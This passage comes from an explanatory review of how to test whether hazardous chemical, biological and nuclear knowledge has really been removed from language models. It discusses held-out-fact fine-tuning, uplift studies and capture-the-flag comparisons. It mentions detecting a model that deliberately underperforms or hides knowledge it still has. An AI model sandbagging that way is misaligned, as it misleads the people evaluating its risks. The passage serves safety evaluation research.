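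The last test in the table avoids much of this difficulty. For example, a developer could take 400 facts that can't be worked out from one another, train each model on 200 of them, and test it on the other 200. If the suppressed model rises from 25% to 60% on the untrained facts, it must have known them already, because the training didn't include them. The other model should stay within about six points of 25%. Training on correct answers should also help counter deliberate underperformance, since it rewards the model for answering as well as it can.

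The facts have to be independent of each other, which is difficult in a science. A model that learns how one virus enters a cell may guess how a related virus does, and its score on the untrained facts would then rise even if it had never known them. The developer also needs a list of true facts about the subject. With a list of yellow-level facts, the developer could check whether the proxy knowledge was suppressed, but would have to assume that the red-level knowledge was too.

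None of these tests can prove that knowledge is absent. O'Brien and colleagues note that attacks like theirs only set a lower limit on how badly a model might behave, since a better attack might recover more. A developer can become more confident that the knowledge is gone as serious attempts to recover it fail, but a single success shows that it is still present.

### From test scores to practical help

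Removing the knowledge may not make the model less useful to an attacker. Li and colleagues discuss the objection that equipment and materials are the real obstacles to making a biological weapon, so a test of knowledge measures the wrong thing. They reply that automation and outsourcing may make the physical work easier, and that some knowledge helps people obtain restricted materials. They add that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if the other obstacles remain. These are reasons to think knowledge matters, but they don't establish how much less help a model gives when its score falls by 30 points.

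Cybersecurity allows a more direct comparison because researchers can safely set practical tasks. The Nova Premier report compares the model with the older Nova Pro on security questions and on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Nova Premier did better on the questions but no better on the challenges. Krishna and colleagues take this to mean that its extra knowledge did not make it better at real attacks. However, content filters stopped the model in at least one challenge before it could write the final attack, so the challenge scores partly reflect the safeguards. Without those filters, the gap between knowledge and practice might be smaller.

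For weapons, the closest available measure is an uplift study. Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person compared with public tools such as a search engine. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unnamed model before its release with 527 people who had little or no training in the relevant science. One group planned an imaginary attack using only the internet, and another used the model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

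The researchers counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved for both new and revised plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. Experts also judged whether the model's teaching matched an expert teacher's.

| Domain | Assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
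| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results are the most informative for anyone relying on test scores. The model's instruction was about equally good in both areas, but it produced material uplift in only one. The quality of a model's answers is therefore an unreliable guide to how much they add to what people can already find. WMDP would not have predicted this either, because it has no radiological section.

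The study's strict rule makes a positive finding more convincing, but it also means that a finding of "no material uplift" doesn't rule out some help. The people who revised their plans with the model also had a second day to work on them, and no group had a second day without the model. Some of the improvement in revised plans may therefore have come from the extra time, although this can't explain better results for new plans.

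Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert estimates of what would have happened. A plan that looks convincing on paper could still fail in the laboratory, and experts may misjudge which errors a beginner would notice and correct. Gupta and colleagues accept this as an unavoidable limit of such research.

Earlier studies were mostly too small to settle the question. Gupta and colleagues describe a trial by the research organisation RAND in which teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The trial found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, but with only 15 teams, it could have missed a moderate effect.

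In the Nova 2.0 Lite report, Krishna and colleagues describe another uplift study, with nearly 800 participants. It also found a meaningful improvement in the radiological domain and placed the model below Amazon's threshold overall. Nemesys Insights worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 82% on WMDP biology and beat the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet the study placed it below the risk threshold for biology. So a model can score high on both tests and still give beginners little measured help, at least in the case of this model. A more capable model, or a user with more training, could give a different result.

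Developers who remove knowledge need evidence about whether lowering a model's score also makes it less helpful. The closest evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues' follow-up. After the first study, the developer trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters, and a second round of testing no longer found material uplift. This shows that safeguards can reduce practical help, but the developer was not trying to remove knowledge, and the reported result doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the filters. With a model like this one, a drop in helpfulness would be hard to detect in biology, the subject of most removal experiments, because the model gave beginners no material uplift there to begin with.
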